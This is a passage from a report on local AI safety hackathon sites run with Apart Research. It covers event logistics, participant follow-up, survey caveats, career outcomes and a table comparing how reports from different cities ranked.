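The election in Bogotá reduced attendance. Several participants told Gelves that they had considered not applying because of it. One of the strongest people he accepted had to work at a polling station and couldn't come, and others arrived late or left early. Gelves hadn't thought to check the date for clashes. Apart sets the date for every site, so a host who finds a clash can't move the weekend. The host can, however, accept more people, leave Sunday morning free for voting and hold the presentations on Saturday.

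### Submission and the local showcase

Bogotá's teams presented their work at 8 pm on Sunday. About 15 people took part, but some teams that submitted reports did not. When a showcase is held before the deadline, teams present unfinished work and lose writing time, but holding it afterwards would require exhausted people to come back on another day. The Budapest host again leaves the choice to the teams, because some prefer to work until the last minute.

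The weekend needs a closing session even if teams don't give presentations. The Chilean event had two days in person followed by two days of remote work, with no closing session before people went home, and some teams felt lost during the remote days. A short meeting to go through the report template, the deadline and where to get help would probably have been enough. The closing session is also the best time to hand out a feedback form. The Budapest host forgot the form twice, and now recommends preparing it in advance and showing a QR code for it during the session.

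The Budapest host suggests taking a day off work earlier in the week, because the host gets tired too, and keeping a document open all weekend to write down mistakes as they happen.

### A track inside a larger hackathon

A group can avoid much of this work by adding an AI safety track to somebody else's event. Georgia Tech's student group ran one at AI ATL, the university's largest AI hackathon, with support from Apart and the AI company Anthropic. Teams in the track had to build evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. First prize was $400 and second prize was $200, and both winning teams got automatic places on the group's introductory course.

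The larger event had about 350 participants and 104 projects. According to *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, 16 teams with about 50 people entered the safety track, but only 6 of their projects were solid and relevant. Teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, so many of the other projects in the safety track had little to do with safety. The group estimated that about 100 people engaged with the subject at least slightly, such as by reading the track page or attending a workshop, and that about 20 engaged more seriously.

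According to Yixiong and Parv, about half of the people who entered the track later joined the group's course or became engaged members. That would be about 25 people, a good result for a student group, though a few of them won their places on the course as part of the prize.

The main drawback was that the group didn't control the event. The event's organizers never really tried to understand the safety track and seemed to find it a chore. It also competed for attention with tracks where people could use tools they already knew. Most participants chose a project by the end of the first day and didn't read announcements online, so the group had little time to persuade them. The group thinks a stronger presence in the building, including a table at check-in, could have doubled the number of solid projects.

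At an Apart site, by contrast, all the participants have already chosen AI safety, and the host can spend the whole weekend helping them. A track seems better for meeting people who would never sign up for an AI safety event, while a site seems better for giving people their first experience of research. The Georgia Tech group was considering both running another track and hosting an Apart site.

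Kran advises against hackathons shorter than two days. Apart had held a few one-day events, and he wrote that they never worked very well except for brainstorming. Teams need time to try ideas and discard them, and winning projects often take shape only on Sunday. He is equally wary of events longer than a weekend. People who are free only at the weekend stay away because they expect to lose to teams that can also work on weekdays. When Apart gave participants three weeks, they spent much less time on their projects than they would have in a weekend.

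## What happens afterwards and how to judge it

The Budapest host warns that people who enjoy a hackathon don't automatically sign up for the group's next course. The host advises emailing participants within a day or two with ways to get involved, interviewing newcomers, and putting a newsletter sign-up in the feedback form. Organizers could also lend or give an introductory book to anyone who took the weekend seriously. But the host admits to not having done "an amazing job" of following up so far.

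The organizers in Chile had the same trouble. They held their event in February 2023 to launch a new student group and recruit for its AI safety course. Many participants were eager to apply, but the group didn't open applications until about two months later. Covarrubias and colleagues wrote that they should have followed up faster and talked more about the group during the event.

In Bogotá, Gelves did more in the first month. He held a picnic, talked to participants one to one, ran a small contest for the best LinkedIn post about the weekend, and shared openings for beginners every day in a WhatsApp group. He also pointed people to BlueDot Impact's courses and an effective altruism conference in New York, so he didn't have to build his own programme. One of the speakers was discussing a possible research group with him.

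The organizers in Mexico, AI Safety México, report that three research centres and the Jalisco state government have engaged with their work since the hackathon, but they don't say how. All four had supplied judges, so recruiting judges may also be a good way to find later partners.

### From a project to the Studio and Fellowship

Apart admits only a few teams to its own follow-on programmes, and the hackathon report serves as the application. According to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart usually invites the top 5 to 20 percent of projects to the Studio, and about 40 percent of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. A site with ten average reports can therefore expect two invitations at most, and probably no team in the Fellowship.

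An invited team has about two weeks to turn its report into a blog post. In its *Blogpost Studio Application*, Apart Research asks for a meaningful improvement, such as plainer language, better graphs, a comparison with the closest earlier work, or more samples. It advises against improving the method at this stage because teams are likely to take on too much. Apart then gives feedback and decides whether to accept the team.

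Teams spend the next four or five weeks writing a research proposal, which can become part of a funding application. Team members can drop out at this point. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, Apart may invite reliable people to join another team even if it rejects their own proposal. The Fellowship then lasts 12 to 24 weeks, and its goal is a published paper.

The whole route is remote and usually takes four to eight months, at 10 or more hours a week. Apart provides project management, computing and travel support, but normally no stipend. This suits people who already have a job. Apart says its participants have a median of 4.3 years of professional experience and only 26 percent are students. A site full of first-year students may therefore send fewer people than the percentages suggest.

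By November 2025, Apart had supported 45 hackathon participants in the Studio since December 2024, and 105 fellows since 2023. Apart says it deliberately supports few people so that it can concentrate its help on the most promising. What happens next for almost everyone at a site therefore depends on the host.

### What participants say in surveys

Sixteen of the 33 people who came to the Bogotá site answered Apart's survey after the hackathon. Fifteen said they were significantly more interested in AI safety. Fourteen were trying to move into the field, and one already worked in it. Nine were continuing their project or starting related work. Nine people answered a shorter survey about the site, and eight of them planned to keep collaborating with people they had met.

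Gelves advises taking the 14 out of 16 with "a pinch of salt". People who disliked the weekend may have been less likely to answer. If none of the 17 who didn't answer was trying to enter the field, the share would be 42 percent instead of 88. Gelves had also favoured applicants who already knew something about AI safety, so some of the 14 may have been trying to enter the field before they came. People's plans just after an exciting weekend are also a poor guide to what they will do six months later.

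The survey also allows a rough comparison with people who weren't at the site. The 31 Colombians who answered it gave an average of 9.4 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the hackathon. The 16 at the site averaged 9.3, so the other 15 must have averaged about 9.5. Since the people who weren't at the site were at least as satisfied, high satisfaction is no evidence for the value of a site. A site may still be much better for making friends or finding collaborators, but the survey didn't compare the two groups on that.

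Apart's best-known survey figure has similar problems. In its 2023 application, Apart Research reported a 9.15 percent increase in participants' own estimates of how likely they were to have a career in AI safety. For someone who had put the chance at 20 percent, this could mean a rise to about 22 percent or to about 29 percent. Apart Research gave the figure as 9.15 percentage points in a later application, so the larger rise is probably the correct reading.

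An increase of nine points would be large for one weekend if it lasted. But Apart doesn't say in either application how many people answered or how long after the event they did so. The first application covers 13 hackathons and the second 19, yet both give the same figure, so Apart probably hadn't updated it. The figure also includes people who took part from home, and Apart doesn't report the sites separately.

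The Chilean survey measures change better. After the event, 26 of about 50 participants rated their current interest and their interest beforehand. Interest in AI safety rose more than interest in AI generally, with effect sizes of 0.54 and 0.32 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The difference is mildly encouraging, because the good mood after a fun weekend should have raised both. But 76 percent of respondents had never heard of AI safety before the event, so their interest could hardly have fallen. The "before" ratings also relied on memory. Covarrubias and colleagues note that such survey effects were hard to account for.

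A host could learn more by contacting everyone who applied, including those who didn't come, and asking them six months later whether they have taken a course, joined a group, applied for a job or done any research. Bogotá had about 119 applicants who weren't accepted and 27 who were accepted but didn't come. These people surely differ from those who came, but comparing the groups would still be more useful than another satisfaction score. Hosts with too many good applicants could also draw lots for the last few places. One site would have too few people for a reliable result, but Apart could combine the results from many sites.

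### Careers

A few people have clearly benefited. The best-documented case from a site is a Condor Camp participant who used a hackathon project to get into the CHERI fellowship, a research programme in Switzerland. That person had attended the camp before the hackathon, so the hackathon brought back someone the organizers already knew.

The Mexican organizers report that Apart selected one of their 19 projects for the Fellowship. The project is about how a middle power could regulate AI to protect its sovereignty. Judging by the dates, the team may only have been starting the Studio, which normally takes about seven weeks. Gelves wrote on 20 July 2026 that Apart's selection was still pending, and AI Safety México and colleagues published their report less than three weeks later, on 8 August. The organizers may have used "Fellowship" for the whole route, or Apart may have let the team skip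 a stage.

In November 2025, Apart Research wrote that organizers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had reported "multiple career transitions" from its events. It gave no names or numbers and acknowledged that it had tracked only limited data on people at local sites. Kran had already written in 2023, in a comment on Apart's application, that Apart hadn't had the capacity to follow everyone's career. Apart says it is now working on better tracking.

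By November 2025, Apart had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organizations across all its work. One of the people placed was an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who joined METR, which evaluates AI models. Apart says he got the job largely because of a hackathon it ran with METR in March 2024. But Apart doesn't say how many of the 30 had attended a local site, or how many would have entered the field anyway, as some people who give up a weekend to study AI safety likely would.

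### Whether the group or the site came first

Cape Town, Toronto and Vietnam have the longest public records, and they are better examples of sites sustaining existing communities than of sites starting new ones. Groups that formed after a hackathon in their city would be evidence that sites start communities, while existing groups that keep hosting and benefit from it would be evidence that sites sustain them.

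AI Safety South Africa hosted or announced a Cape Town site for at least five Apart hackathons between July 2025 and June 2026. The earliest with a public listing is the *AISSA x Apart Research Sprint*. The group predates that sprint. At least eight months earlier, Hyams, a co-founder of AI Safety Cape Town, was raising money to pay teaching assistants for a course. Hyams now directs AI Safety South Africa, which seems to be AI Safety Cape Town under a new name or its successor.

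Frequent hosting did not clearly build a regular crowd in Cape Town. Luma lists five attendees in July, one at AI Safety South Africa's site in late October, 13 in November and two in January. The November event was part of Apart's largest hackathon, so publicity for the global event may have mattered more than the group's hosting experience. Luma's lists may also omit people who registered only with Apart. In June 2026, the group added a site in Johannesburg, and the two cities produced 23 reports.

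The group also does more than host hackathons. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a research fellowship that the group ran in Cape Town with the foundation's support. A programme like that gives people a reason to stay for months and probably does more to hold a group together than an occasional weekend hackathon.

Toronto had its first site in March 2023, almost two years before its current host, Trajectory Labs, opened in January 2025. There is no sign that the first site led to the founding of Trajectory Labs, which started with money from Open Philanthropy. Trajectory Labs offers free desks to more than 30 people, most of them already working in AI safety or moving into it. It holds several events a week, and one of its members helps run a separate Toronto AI Safety Meetup. It has hosted at least three Apart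 hackathons, which would be a small part of its calendar.

Vietnam has had sites since 2023, but under different hosts. Fulbright University Vietnam hosted one in Ho Chi Minh City in March 2023. The next known site was in Hanoi, where Hanoi AI Safety Network hosted *Apart Lab's Agent Security Hackathon* in 2024. In June 2026, there were sites in Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh City and Da Nang, and AnToàn.AI hosted at least the first two.

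Hanoi AI Safety Network is the best example of hackathons helping a group grow. It began as a two-person reading group. By the end of its first year, it reported 21 graduates of its introductory courses and eight hackathon projects, one of which won first place. Four members had become research fellows at Apart. The group also met for three or four hours on Sunday afternoons, so the hackathons don't account for all of this progress. But the hackathons gave members a way to do research and get noticed outside Vietnam, which a reading group alone could not easily have done.

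Other hosts also had a group first. AI Safety Colombia had a budget before the Bogotá site, and the students at Georgia Tech were running a group before they considered becoming an Apart "node", as *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* puts it. The Chilean event came closest to starting a group, but a few students had already decided to form one. This is unsurprising, since an event needs someone local to organize it. Individuals hosted in Lusaka and Santa Cruz in June 2026, and whether those cities have active groups in a year or two would be a better test of whether hosting leads to new groups.

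The record is also biased towards success, because groups that survive keep their websites and announce their next event, while a group that disbanded after one hackathon may leave no record.

### How the projects ranked

The June 2026 hackathon allows a comparison of the reports themselves. Gelves published how many projects from each site city reached the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of the 216 reports. The last row is what remains after subtracting the site cities, so it is approximate:

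| City | Reports | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Cape Town | 14 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| New Delhi | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mérida | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hanoi | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harare | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
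| Florianópolis | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Da Nang | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guadalajara, Santa Cruz, Lusaka, Dodoma | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 17 site cities | 129 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Everywhere else | 87 | 6 | 12 | 13 |

Site cities produced 30 of the roughly 43 reports in the top fifth. That is 23 percent of the reports from site cities, compared with 15 percent of those from everywhere else. Without Bogotá, the site cities' rate is 20 percent, the average for all entries.

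But the advantage disappears nearer the top. Only 8 percent of reports from site cities reached the top tenth, compared with about 14 percent from everywhere else. Someone could easily argue for or against sites by choosing the cut-off that suits them.

The last row, for everywhere else, also looks odd because it has 12 reports in the top tenth but only one in the next tenth. Tied scores could explain this. If Apart included every project tied at the cut-off, the top fifth would contain more than 43 reports, the count of 13 for everywhere else would be too low, and the site cities' lead would shrink further.

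Even a clear lead wouldn't show that meeting in person improves research. Some of the teams counted under a site city may have worked at home. Cities with sites also tend to have large universities and an active AI safety group, so their teams would probably do well without a shared room. Bogotá had the best results of any large site, but Gelves had selected its participants and provided mentors all weekend, so the table can't separate the effects of the applicants, the mentors and the house.

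Counting winners is a worse measure, because Apart allotted the six winning places by region. An excellent report from Cape Town could lose while an equally good one from Bogotá won. Colombian teams took three of the places with 17 of the 216 reports, and no site city other than Bogotá had a winner, although two of Cape Town's reports were in the top tenth. Bogotá's three reports in the top 5 percent are better evidence of its success, because they were ranked against reports from every region.

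### Whether the reports are any good

A ranking shows which reports judges preferred, but all of them could still be poor. Araujo worried about this when he donated to Apart in 2023. He also wondered whether Apart put too much emphasis on publishing work that might not deserve it, though he saw that peer review would give teams useful feedback.

Kran replied in the comments on Apart Research's application that judges had "generally been pleasantly surprised" by the quality of the projects, given how little time teams had. He pointed to papers that had come out of the hackathons and invited people to read the projects themselves. He also defended publication as a goal, arguing that a deadline makes teams finish their work and usually leads them to produce code, a talk and a website too.

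By November 2025, hackathon teams had submitted 485 reports, and Apart's fellows had 22 peer-reviewed papers. Selected teams wrote those papers after months of support. The papers show that a good weekend project can become real research, but they provide little evidence of how good the typical report is. An experienced researcher could learn more about that by reading 20 reports chosen at random.

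Araujo didn't think the quality of the projects was the core of the hackathons' value, and the Budapest host also cares more about the people than about their first projects. That seems right for a site aimed at beginners, since a judge spends half an hour on a naive report and someone who stays in the field may contribute for decades. But a host who takes this view can't use the rankings as proof of success and has to find out who stayed.

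### The organizer's time

Finding out who stayed takes time, and so does nearly all the other work after the weekend. Gelves thinks time is what limits a local community. He found enough applicants and money, but had to fit the organizing around a full-time job. Participants now want to keep working, and he says a part-time volunteer can't give them enough support. He would like to organize full-time, running regular hackathons and supporting the projects and study groups that come out of them.

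He was asking for funding to do this, so he had a reason to emphasize the problem. Lack of money is also part of the problem, since a salary would pay for the time. Still, the other hosts' experience supports him. In Chile, the course started late even though people were eager to join, and the Budapest host knew how to follow up but hadn't done it well.

Money doesn't always solve the problem, because a group also needs someone willing and able to lead it. Gelves is still looking for an experienced co-director. The organizer of Hanoi AI Safety Network left for a research fellowship after the network's first year. This was good news for AI safety research, but the network was left looking for a new leader even though it had funding to continue.
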